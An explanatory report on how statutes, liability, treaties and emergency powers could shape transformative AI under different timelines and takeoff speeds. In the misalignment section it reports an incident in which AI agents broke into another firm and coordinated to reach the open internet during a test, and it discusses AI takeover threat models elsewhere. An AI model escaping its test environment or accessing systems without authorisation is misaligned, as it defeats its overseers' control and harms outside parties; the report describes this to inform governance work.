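# How Law Could Shape the Long-Term Effects of Transformative AI Under Different Scenarios

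## What do "transformative AI", "takeoff" and "legal intervention" mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. AI had not done that by the end of 2026, but several companies are trying to build systems that would, and the effects could last for centuries. People disagree about whether law can do much to shape those effects. Some of the disagreement is about how quickly legislatures move, whether companies obey the law, and what courts can fix afterwards. But much of it comes from different expectations about AI. For example, a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate may help a great deal if transformative AI is thirty years away, but very little if it is eighteen months away.

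The Legal Priorities Project, a research group founded by scholars at Harvard in 2019 and now called the Institute for Law and AI, posed roughly this question in its review of 2022. The review listed questions the group had tackled, including which theories of change describe the impacts of increasingly transformative AI, followed by "What is the role of legal interventions under different scenarios and assumptions?" The group's research agenda, Winter's *Legal priorities research* (2021), had started much more broadly, with the greatest risks and opportunities for humanity and what legal research could do about them. When Winter, Schuett, Martínez and their co-authors announced the agenda, they named AI as one of four focus areas, alongside synthetic biology, the design of institutions and research on research. By the end of 2022, the group was moving AI towards the centre of its work.

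A theory of change is an explanation of how an action is expected to lead, step by step, to a desired outcome. For example, a reporting law makes a company disclose a dangerous capability, a regulator responds by halting the company's next project, and engineers then have time to fix the fault. If one step fails, the law may not help achieve the outcome.

### Transformative AI, timelines and takeoff

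Transformative AI is defined by its effects. An AI that could do every office job better and more cheaply than people would be transformative if firms used it, but not if it sat unused in a laboratory. Related terms are defined by ability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also distinguish between what a system can do, whether people deploy it, and whether society changes as a result. Law can act at each of these points. For instance, a medical regulator can keep a capable system out of hospitals.

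A survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a rough idea of how likely such a large change is. The institute asked its panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver, which ranks electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. These figures imply about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040 if the industrial revolution belongs at level 9 with agriculture, or about 70% if it belongs at level 8 with electricity.

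Timelines are estimates of when transformative AI, or some milestone on the way to it, will arrive. Forecasters usually state them as medians, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads that forecasting group, put his median for an "automated coder" at mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

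Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three speeds. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. For example, a takeoff would be fast if copies of an AI that equals its company's best researchers took only a week to build a successor far beyond any human. Bostrom argued that a slow takeoff leaves time to create new institutions, a moderate one leaves time only to use existing institutions, and a fast one leaves people hardly any time to deliberate. His moderate category is awkward for lawyers because a legislature can do much more in four years than in four months. This report therefore calls a takeoff fast if it lasts months or less, and slow if it lasts years or decades.

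When human-level AI arrives is a separate question from how fast it improves afterward, which is what "takeoff" describes. Human-level AI could arrive next year and improve gradually, or arrive in 2060 and improve enormously within weeks.

### Misalignment and lock-in

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In late July 2026, the AI company OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into another firm, Hugging Face, without the researchers' knowledge. OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, according to Insider.gr's September 2026 *Bloomberg* article.

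Lock-in is a state of affairs, good or bad, that becomes very hard to change for a very long time. For example, Article V of the United States Constitution forbids any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. The framers wrote the rule in 1787, and today fewer than 600,000 people in Wyoming still elect as many senators as some 39 million in California. The worry is that AI could lock things in more firmly than a constitution can, such as by giving a government soldiers and police who never refuse an order.

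### Two meanings of "control"

Worries about "control" of AI can be about whether anyone can control AI systems at all or about which people will, and the two are easy to confuse. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or "the government is overthrown". The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano has AI takeover in mind, meaning AI systems gain power that people can no longer take back. But the quoted words could also describe an overthrow by a general or a chief executive whose AI does exactly as he says.

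Concern about the second kind of control is also widespread. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, an international panel that reports every five years, found that a few American and Chinese developers account for the most advanced AI. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the panel's main points the international concern about who will own such AI and who will have access to it.

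Who owns an AI company matters little if nobody can control its systems, but if somebody can, almost everything depends on who that is and what constrains them. A legal measure can also help with one of these problems and worsen the other. For example, a law that gathered all advanced AI into a single government project might make the systems easier to supervise, but it would also put them under the control of fewer people.

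### Kinds of legal intervention

A legal intervention makes, changes, uses or enforces a legal rule or power. A company's own safety policy does not count, and neither does a promise that no court can enforce. The main kinds look like this in practice:

| Kind | A real example |
|---|---|
| Statute | California's SB 53 (2025) obliges the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. |
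| Agency regulation | Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to China. |
| Enforcement of existing law | In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority used privacy law against ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about a month. |
| Liability | The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024) tells member states to make producers pay for injuries from defective software, AI included, whether or not the producer was careless. |
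| Treaty | The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, commits its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. |
| Emergency power | In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. |
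| Constitutional rule | Article 20a of Germany's Basic Law makes the state responsible to future generations for the natural foundations of life. In 2021 the Constitutional Court relied partly on it when it found a climate statute inadequate. |

Lawyers also sort rules by when they apply. *Ex ante* law applies before harm occurs, through licences, audits and bans, while *ex post* law applies afterwards, through liability and punishment. For example, a driving test is ex ante, and the damages a driver pays after a crash are ex post. The EU uses both on the same products. Its AI Act of 2024 sets duties that developers must meet before they sell a high-risk system, and the liability directive determines who pays if the system still injures someone.

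To write a good ex ante rule, a lawmaker has to know roughly what the danger is before anyone has been harmed. A court that awards damages can judge an accident with hindsight, but it needs a claimant who is alive and a company that can still pay. Ex post law also affects conduct in advance, because it gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but only to the extent that they expect to pay for it.

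### When, and how fast?

Current forecasts run from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human research team without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. A survey of 1,580 researchers, described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gave even odds that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree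 before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens before 2039 and a 25% chance that it happens after 2065. For the panel's superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, the median year was 2047.

Definitions account for part of this spread. The Forecasting Research Institute set a high bar by requiring a commercial system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the survey that Portfolio describes, the date was 2042 when the question was about automating every task and 2098 when it was about automating every occupation, and the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the 56-year gap. (It ran in December 2024, had a response rate of 10%, and probably reached too few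 researchers at the leading companies.) Forecasts would still differ even with common definitions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still come to very different dates.

The early end of the range moved a long way in 2026. As late as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures forecasters, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His group changed its mind mainly because of a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that it was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, since Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary,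 according to Mother Jones.

The later forecasts also have a weakness. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts somewhat less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short record for judging a forecast for 2050, but the results are still a reason not to treat the panel's dates as the safe ones. The panel also gave those dates in April and May, before the METR report.

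There is less evidence about the speed of takeoff. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its model to account for the training a developer must do before a software improvement takes effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would make takeoff last at least six months. He thought five years or more quite unlikely once AI speeds up work on hardware as well. He measured from the automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, a somewhat earlier period than Bostrom's. In a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues cite, superintelligence arrives in around a year if AI can drive its own progress through software alone. These figures suggest a takeoff lasting between months and a few years, which could count as either fast or slow, and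 they come from a small group of forecasters.

### Why reason by scenario

Planning for the average forecast can hide the risk that a law will come too late. Suppose, for simplicity, that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in two years or in twenty-four, and that a law needs five years to have any effect. The average wait is thirteen years, which seems to leave plenty of time, but there is a 50% chance that AI will arrive before the law has any effect.

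Sarma and colleagues, who directed language models to draft their text, advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is, and the same approach would suit AI. Zvi considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it assumes 2027 and has no fallback in case AI takes longer.

The possibility of legal intervention is another reason to work this way, because the AI Futures dates hold only if nobody deliberately slows development. The AI Futures Project clarified in August that its dates leave out government intervention. A statute that slowed development would push them back. The shortest forecasts therefore describe just one of several scenarios, in which law has done nothing to slow AI down.

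## By what routes could a law change the long-term future?

A law could affect the long run by slowing AI down, but also by making developers more careful, giving officials a warning they would otherwise have missed, or determining which country has the best systems.

### Seven routes

*Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a literature review by the international law scholar Matthijs Maas, covers most of the legal tools described here. The grouping into seven routes is this report's own.

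A law can delay AI development long enough for safety research to advance. Suppose a legislature bans training runs above a certain size for three years. Developers wait, researchers spend the three years learning to detect misalignment, and the systems that eventually arrive are less likely to escape control. Licences, staged reviews and limits on advanced chips can have the same effect more gradually. This fails if developers in another country carry on, if nobody uses the delay, or if the rule goes out of date. During the Cold War, American officials struggled to update export controls on high-performance computers as fast as the hardware improved. Specialists also disagree about whether delay helps. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), the head of AI governance grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy described hundreds of hours of discussion with veterans of the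 field, who had very little consensus on whether faster or slower progress in AI would mean less risk. One reason for doubt is that a pause that binds only careful developers lets others catch up.

Law can also increase the effort that goes into safety without changing the development schedule. A company that expects to pay for accidents, or that must pass a test before it sells a model, has a reason to hire more safety engineers, who may then find a flaw while the system is still weak enough to correct. Managers also have a reason to heed an employee's memo, because they know a written warning makes it easier for a court to hold the company liable later. Sometimes removing a rule helps. Competition law can make rival developers afraid to agree on common safety standards, since such agreements may look like cartels. *Advanced AI Governance* gives an example from nuclear security. In the late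 2000s the United States wanted to help Pakistan secure its nuclear arsenal, but American law forbade exporting permissive action links (coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon) to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Reporting laws work by informing decision-makers. For example, a developer might report that its model can help design a pathogen, and the government could then restrict access before anyone misuses the model. A statute could also have given a regulator the right to read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report. Because someone must still decide to act on the information, reporting achieves little if officials have no power to act or are afraid to use it. Bad information can also do harm. Between 1957 and 1962, the United States built up its intercontinental missiles to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned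 out not to exist. A public filing that wrongly suggested an AI company was close to superintelligence could have a similar effect on its competitors, though a confidential filing would be less likely to.

Law could also help determine who holds the most capable AI. Export controls keep chips from some countries, merger law can stop one company from buying its rivals, and a government can nationalise a developer. If AI gives its owners great power over everyone else, these measures will affect who has that power. Nuclear weapons are an encouraging precedent. According to *Advanced AI Governance*, 74 states decided to build or use nuclear reactors, and 69 of those looked capable of pursuing a weapon at some point. Only ten acquired one, and seven more started programmes but gave them up. Treaties were partly responsible, but American pressure, export controls and domestic politics also held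 states back. AI may be harder to contain, because a thief can steal a trained model by copying its files, whereas building a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium.

Law might shape the behaviour of AI systems directly. A statute could require law-following AI, meaning agents that refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. A general planning a coup would then have to persuade human officers to help him plan the arrests, because his AI systems would refuse. Legal scholars have also proposed giving AI systems a trustee's duties of loyalty, or using human rights as limits on what a system may do. These proposals give engineers something definite to aim for, but they do not explain how to make a system reliably obey. If researchers cannot solve that problem, agents may still break the law despite the statute.

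Law could also make society better at absorbing harm, for example by speeding up the approval of new vaccines, requiring hospitals to keep working when their networks fail, or paying for the repair of vulnerable software. AI-assisted attacks would still happen, but fewer would grow into disasters from which society could not recover. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) considers it probably infeasible or undesirable to prevent many high-risk systems from spreading widely, so it sees a case for speeding up defensive technologies. It expects entrepreneurs, engineers and funders to do much of this work. Lawyers often contribute by removing barriers to adopting these technologies. This route offers much less protection against an AI takeover, which would leave no chance to recover.

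Finally, a law can set rules that last. A constitution might forbid governments from using AI to cancel elections, and later governments, courts and perhaps AI systems might still treat the rule as binding long after the people who wrote it have died. But a rule can stay in force and still fail to achieve its purpose. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which is still in force, forbids states from stationing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union got around it with the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, whose warheads would have entered orbit and come down before completing a full circuit.

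Most laws would work through several of these routes at once. A licensing system for advanced AI could give society more time to prepare, make developers test more and let the government see who is building what. It could also limit the technology to the few companies that can afford a licence.

### Which strategies rely on law?

People who agree on all seven routes may still disagree about which to pursue, because they expect different things from AI and governments. *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (Maas, 2022) sorts such views into 15 "strategic perspectives". Each combines assumptions about AI and politics with a view of what success would look like and what to do first. Maas described the work as tentative, and the fifteenth entry is a placeholder for perspectives he had not thought of.

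Four of the perspectives depend heavily on law. What Maas calls the anticipatory perspective favours making rules today specifically for future transformative AI. For instance, a parliament might require any developer whose system can carry out AI research without human help to stop and apply for permission to continue. The rule would then already be in place when somebody builds such a system, but lawmakers would have to describe the system in advance, which is difficult. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023) points out that people may be able to call an AI "transformative" only after it has spread through the economy, which makes the word a poor trigger for a legal duty. A threshold of computing power is easier to measure, but it may not track the dangerous abilities that lawmakers care about. A list of those abilities would target the danger more directly but would probably omit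 some. It can also be hard to win political attention for rules about future technology. In the mid-2000s, campaigners failed to get "killer robots" onto the agenda for humanitarian disarmament because the subject seemed too speculative.

Supporters of the path-setting perspective want laws and principles for today's AI systems that will serve as good precedents for later ones. A court that holds a company responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer may unintentionally start a line of cases that eventually covers autonomous agents. Concepts can also set precedents. The US military's decision to treat the internet as "cyberspace", one more domain of conflict, led to a new military command and affected how lawyers later applied international law to cyber operations. Path-setting doesn't require convincing a legislature that superintelligence is coming. But precedents take years to build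 up, and a principle that suits a weak system may be wrong for a strong one. For example, a rule that a human must approve every important decision works when the human understands the decision, but may fail when a stronger system's decisions are too complex for the human to understand.

Supporters of the adaptation-enabling perspective worry most about being stuck with institutions that no longer fit. They would accept a modest law now if it is easy to change later. Useful tools include technology-neutral wording and framework conventions, which are treaties that state general duties and leave the details to later agreements. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances is a good model because its parties can vote to tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty, and the new limits bind members without another ratification. In a later book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*,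 Maas argues that many approaches will be too static unless they adapt to changes in AI, in international law and in the politics around both. However, a future government can use the same flexibility to weaken a rule. Even quick amendment procedures take time, and in a takeoff that lasts weeks, a flexible rule could be as outdated as a rigid one.

The containing perspective requires the most from law. Its supporters want countries to coordinate to delay or prevent transformative AI. This would probably take a treaty, controls on chips, inspections and a way to deal with countries that cheat. States have given up dangerous technologies before, and treaty commitments and bureaucratic infighting helped to end work on nuclear-powered aircraft and on radiological "death dust" weapons. But private companies did not stand to make a fortune from those projects. Containment also has to keep working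 for as long as the danger lasts, whereas an anticipatory rule might have to work only once.

Other perspectives give law a very small role. Those who favour pivotal engineering expect a single technical test, aligning the first AGI. Its developers would then carry out a "pivotal act", a decisive step that prevents anyone else from releasing an unsafe system. Law might protect the laboratory from spies in the meantime, but it might also obstruct the pivotal act, since a step drastic enough to stop every other developer could well be illegal. Partisans choose an actor they trust, such as a company or country, and help it build the technology first. They might welcome a subsidy for that actor or a ban on exports to its rivals. They see less need for rules that bind the actor they support, though they would badly need such rules if they had chosen the wrong one.

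Sceptics would wait and see. Some think transformative AI is impossible, others that long-term effects should not take priority, and others that nobody can reliably shape a future this uncertain. A sceptic can still support a law against discriminatory hiring software, but would have to justify it by its effects on job applicants now.

Most of the remaining perspectives give law a supporting role or leave the choice of tools open. In the exploratory perspective, research comes before action, while prosaic engineering concentrates on alignment tools for existing systems and safer practices at AI laboratories. Coalitional strategists want a joint programme to build AI, which would presumably need a treaty if it involved several countries. Network-building means preparing advisers for a future crisis, and environment-shaping means improving institutions and norms in general. The system-changing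 view is that a good outcome requires fundamental changes in the world, and the prioritarian view is that other existential risks come first.

Maas also stated his own weakly held preferences. By default, he favoured a mixture that included path-setting and adaptation-enabling law, research, alignment work on existing systems, network-building and environment-shaping. If timelines were extremely short and the odds of alignment reasonably good, he would switch to anticipatory law and pivotal engineering. If alignment was very unlikely to succeed, he would switch to containing. He acknowledged that his training in governance and international law probably biased him towards regulation, and that he disliked taking far-reaching, hard-to-reverse steps with little information.

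Extremely short timelines would push a lawyer towards new legislation because, although legislatures work slowly, precedents take even longer. With only two years left, a court has hardly any time to develop a useful doctrine from chatbot cases, but a legislature in a hurry might still pass a short statute aimed at the systems it fears. Maas did not say how short "extremely short" is, but the AI Futures Project's latest forecast would surely qualify. Under his scheme, someone who accepts that forecast and also thinks alignment is going badly would favour containment.

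A commenter on Maas's post objected to choosing between perspectives. The commenter identified with ten of them and preferred to list ways to improve the future, such as improving policy or coordinating to slow capability gains, and pursue whichever opportunities arise. Maas largely agreed. He accepted that people can combine these approaches and thought that doing so was probably best under present uncertainty. But he added that someone with firm views about the scenario would favor some approaches over others, and that some of them interfere with each other. For example, an anticipatory campaign would have people talk openly to policymakers about AGI, a subject some advocates of path-setting would rather avoid.

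The objection seems right about beliefs but less convincing about legislation. One person can support flexible rules, good precedents and a power to halt training, but a legislature has limited time for AI in any one year, and a bill that attempts all of these may not pass. Another commenter noticed a related limit of the scheme. Someone's perspective reveals a good deal about how optimistic they are about technology and government, but several perspectives are compatible with the same degree of optimism. Two people could therefore agree about timelines and alignment and still support different bills.

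### How work on governance has its effect

Even if someone knows which law they want, it may be unclear how work done today will help bring it about. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2020) describes one answer, the political scientist Allan Dafoe's "asset-decision model". Researchers first create assets, such as technical solutions, a shared understanding of the risks, or advisers whom leaders trust. Later, these assets help someone, perhaps a general, a diplomat or a chief executive, to make an important decision well.

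This gives a broader view of what legal research is for. In what Dafoe calls the product model, a researcher's contribution is the written answer, such as a draft treaty. In the field-building model, which he prefers, the larger benefit is that the researcher now understands treaties on AI, knows others who do, and has the standing to be heard. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. He was directing a research centre in the field when he made this personal estimate, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it, but his point does not depend on the exact figure.

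Dafoe's main illustration is the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs as early as 1913, and his writing helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee a dangerous arms race. But when governments took up the problem in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details that nobody could have planned for thirty years earlier, such as Soviet espionage and disputes over Eastern Europe. The most serious proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, drew on the technical brilliance of people such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, nearly stopped it, and the American negotiator Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that a blueprint for the international control of AI written many years in advance is almost certain to fail, though writing one can still be good preparation.

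That conclusion is a stronger argument against detailed anticipatory laws than against a standing authority, which is a legal power that a legislature creates in advance for use only if certain conditions arise. The statute can specify who may order a halt and what evidence they need, and leave the terms of the order to people who can see the situation. The field-building argument also weakens as the decisive moment approaches, and a finished draft bill becomes more valuable relative to a promising student. A law student who took an interest in AI in 2020 may be advising a minister by now, but one who begins today will probably still be studying in 2027.

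Dafoe also connects the speed of takeoff with where effort should go. If one expects a single system to soon improve itself rapidly and gain a decisive advantage, it makes sense to concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it. In law, that would mean rules for perhaps half a dozen companies. He contrasts this with two broader scenarios. In one, many AI systems and services interact in a kind of ecology, and none dominates. In the other, AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and it changes wages, surveillance and the balance of military power. In both, existing institutions are more likely to shape the outcome, so competition law, labour law and arms control all become relevant.

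Liability is also harder to assign under the broader pictures. Dafoe points out that the combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, and that it is hard to blame any one person or group for these effects. He calls such dangers structural risks. A car crash victim can sue the driver, but nobody can sue the engine's inventor for its role in blitzkrieg. If AI does its long-term damage in a similar way, by gradually making voters or workers less important, courts would have no obvious defendant, so a legislature would have to change the conditions that produce the damage.

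### A simple way to value a law

The considerations so far fit into a rough formula, which is this report's own:

Value of a law = the sum, over all scenarios, of P(scenario) × P(in force in time) × P(obeyed in the decisive period) × change in the chance of a good outcome × share of the effect that lasts

P stands for probability. Each factor after the first is an estimate for the scenario in question, and "obeyed" assumes that the law is already in force. The decisive period is the time during which the long-run outcome largely gets settled. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* calls a similar period "AI crunch time" and offers the guess that, if it comes before 2100, it will most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. Only obedience during the decisive period counts here, so the "obeyed" factor is zero for a law that companies follow until the year before the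 period begins and then ignore.

Suppose there are two scenarios. In the fast one, transformative AI arrives soon and takeoff is quick, and in the slow one both take much longer. A legislature is choosing between a liability statute and a pause power, which is a minister's standing authority to order developers to stop training. The numbers below are invented, and the share of the effect that lasts is always 1.

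| Measure | Scenario | In force in time | Obeyed in the decisive period | Change in the chance of a good outcome | Value in that scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability statute | Fast | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| Liability statute | Slow | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3 points | 1.89 points |
| Pause power | Fast | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10 points | 2.0 points |
| Pause power | Slow | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2 points | 1.12 points |

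A "point" is one percentage point, so a law that adds 2 points might raise the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 62%. Liability does badly in the fast scenario, mostly because the example assumes that companies in a race give little weight to lawsuits that will take years. The pause power does well there because a halt at the right moment would make a large difference, even though the minister may well not have the power in time and developers might defy the order.

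To compare the two measures overall, weight each value by the probability of its scenario. If the fast scenario has a probability of 20%, liability is worth 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.89 = 1.55 points, and the pause power is worth 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.12 = 1.30. At 50% the order is reversed, with liability at about 1.05 points and the pause power at 1.56. The change comes where the two totals are equal. If p is the probability of the fast scenario, that is where

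0.2p + 1.89(1 − p) = 2.0p + 1.12(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.77 / 2.57, or about 30%. Two legislators could therefore agree on every number in the table and still vote for different bills, because one puts the fast scenario at 20% and the other at 50%.

They could also agree about the scenarios but disagree about whether developers would obey a pause order. If the chance of obedience in the fast scenario is 25% instead of 50%, the value of the pause power there falls from 2.0 to 1.0 points, and the power becomes the better measure only when the fast scenario is more than about 49% likely. So people who seem to disagree about AI timelines may actually disagree about whether a company would obey a minister. Researchers can at least partly investigate that question in advance, for instance by studying how quickly a regulator could detect a training run that continued after the order.

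The formula values each law separately, although laws affect one another. A reporting statute might do little alone but make a pause power much more effective, because the minister would know whom to order to stop. Adding the two laws' separate scores would miss this benefit. The formula also treats the probabilities of the scenarios as fixed, although a successful pause could turn a fast scenario into a slower one. And it omits the law's downsides, including any medical advances that a pause would delay and other bills the legislature could have passed in that session.

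A single number for the change in the chance of a good outcome can also hide disagreement about whether a law helps at all. Suppose one expert thinks a pause power would add 10 points in some scenario, and another thinks it would subtract 6 because a would-be autocrat could use it to shut down every developer except his own. The average is a gain of 2 points, which suggests that the law helps slightly, though neither expert thinks so. Such disagreements may be common, since Open Philanthropy's head of AI governance grants found little consensus about which goals would help at all. The formula also treats the future as either good or bad, so it doesn't distinguish a tolerable future from an excellent one or specify who gets to judge.

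The formula assigns no value to a law that fails to pass in time. But according to Dafoe, a failed bill can still leave behind officials who know how to write a better one. The formula also omits option value, the benefit of being able to wait, learn more and choose later. Option value is much of the reason for creating a power that may never be needed.

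## Can law be made in time if transformative AI is near, and what changes if it is far off?

Lawyers call it the pacing problem when technology changes faster than the law that governs it. A statute may take effect too late to matter or describe systems that developers no longer build, and both nearly happened to the European Union's AI Act.

### How long AI statutes take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and modelled it on product safety law. The rules depended on what an AI system was for, so software that screened job applicants would face more checks than a spam filter. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people could use for almost anything. Hadfield (2026) notes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that this led to major last-minute revisions. Negotiators added duties for general-purpose models, the systems on which products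 like ChatGPT run.

| Date | Step | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and the member states agree on the main terms | 2.6 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3.3 |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, apply | 3.8 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 4.3 |
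| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 5.3 |
| December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 6.6 |
| August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products | 7.3 |

Even counted from the release of ChatGPT, when the need for rules on general-purpose models became obvious, the wait for enforcement is more than three and a half years.

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and the change became law in July 2026, days before the August 2026 deadline. So the EU can amend a major AI law in about eight months, at least when a deadline is close and the amendment gives companies more time.

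American states have been faster. A California senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026, about 12 months after its introduction. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June, and the governor signed it in December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction. Illinois had approved a third law, SB 315, by June 2026.

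These laws cover only "frontier" developers, the few companies that train the most advanced models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the laws with each other and with the EU's rules. All three state laws make developers assess and reduce catastrophic risks and publish their plan for doing so. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while SB 53's deadline depends on the incident's severity. The Illinois law also requires an outside evaluator. Early versions of RAISE included that requirement, and legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025, but it was later removed from both.

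The states were quick partly because they accepted weaker requirements. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that duty. CSIS finds that the most demanding bills failed, while those close to what companies already did became law. SB 53 was also a second attempt by the senator who introduced SB 1047, and counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, California took 23 months.

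### Congress and the states

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Much of the argument in Washington has been about pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the main attempts to override state laws over the following year were this order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

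Political pressure can keep a state bill from passing, even though an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Utah's HB 286 would have required published safety plans and incident reports. It cleared a House committee without dissent but failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before the original law's main duties took effect.

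The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the original text would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need Republican votes to end a filibuster, which takes 60 senators, or to override a veto, which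 takes two-thirds of each chamber.

How much harm pre-emption does depends on when transformative AI arrives. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a House draft that would have frozen state rules for three years. If transformative AI is twenty years away, such a freeze would do little lasting harm and may lead to a better national law. If it is two years away, the freeze would keep state legislatures, the fastest in the country, from acting until after it arrives. The Utah bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, objected to such a freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

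### Three years or fifteen

Suppose a legislature starts work on a new AI law in January 2027. At California's pace, the law would take effect in January 2028, at New York's in November 2028, and at the EU's in about April 2032. If transformative AI arrives at the start of 2030, the two American schedules would leave between one and two years of enforcement beforehand, while the EU law would take effect more than two years afterward. If transformative AI arrives during 2027, as the AI Futures Project's forecast allows, even a law made at California's pace would come too late.

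These figures are optimistic because they describe only bills that passed. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or about 12%, according to a trade group's count in Broadband Breakfast. Many of the rest were duplicates or had nothing to do with advanced AI, so 12% is not the chance that a serious safety bill becomes law. Still, the low rate is a reason to set the "in force in time" factor for a new statute well below 1, even when there is enough time to pass one.

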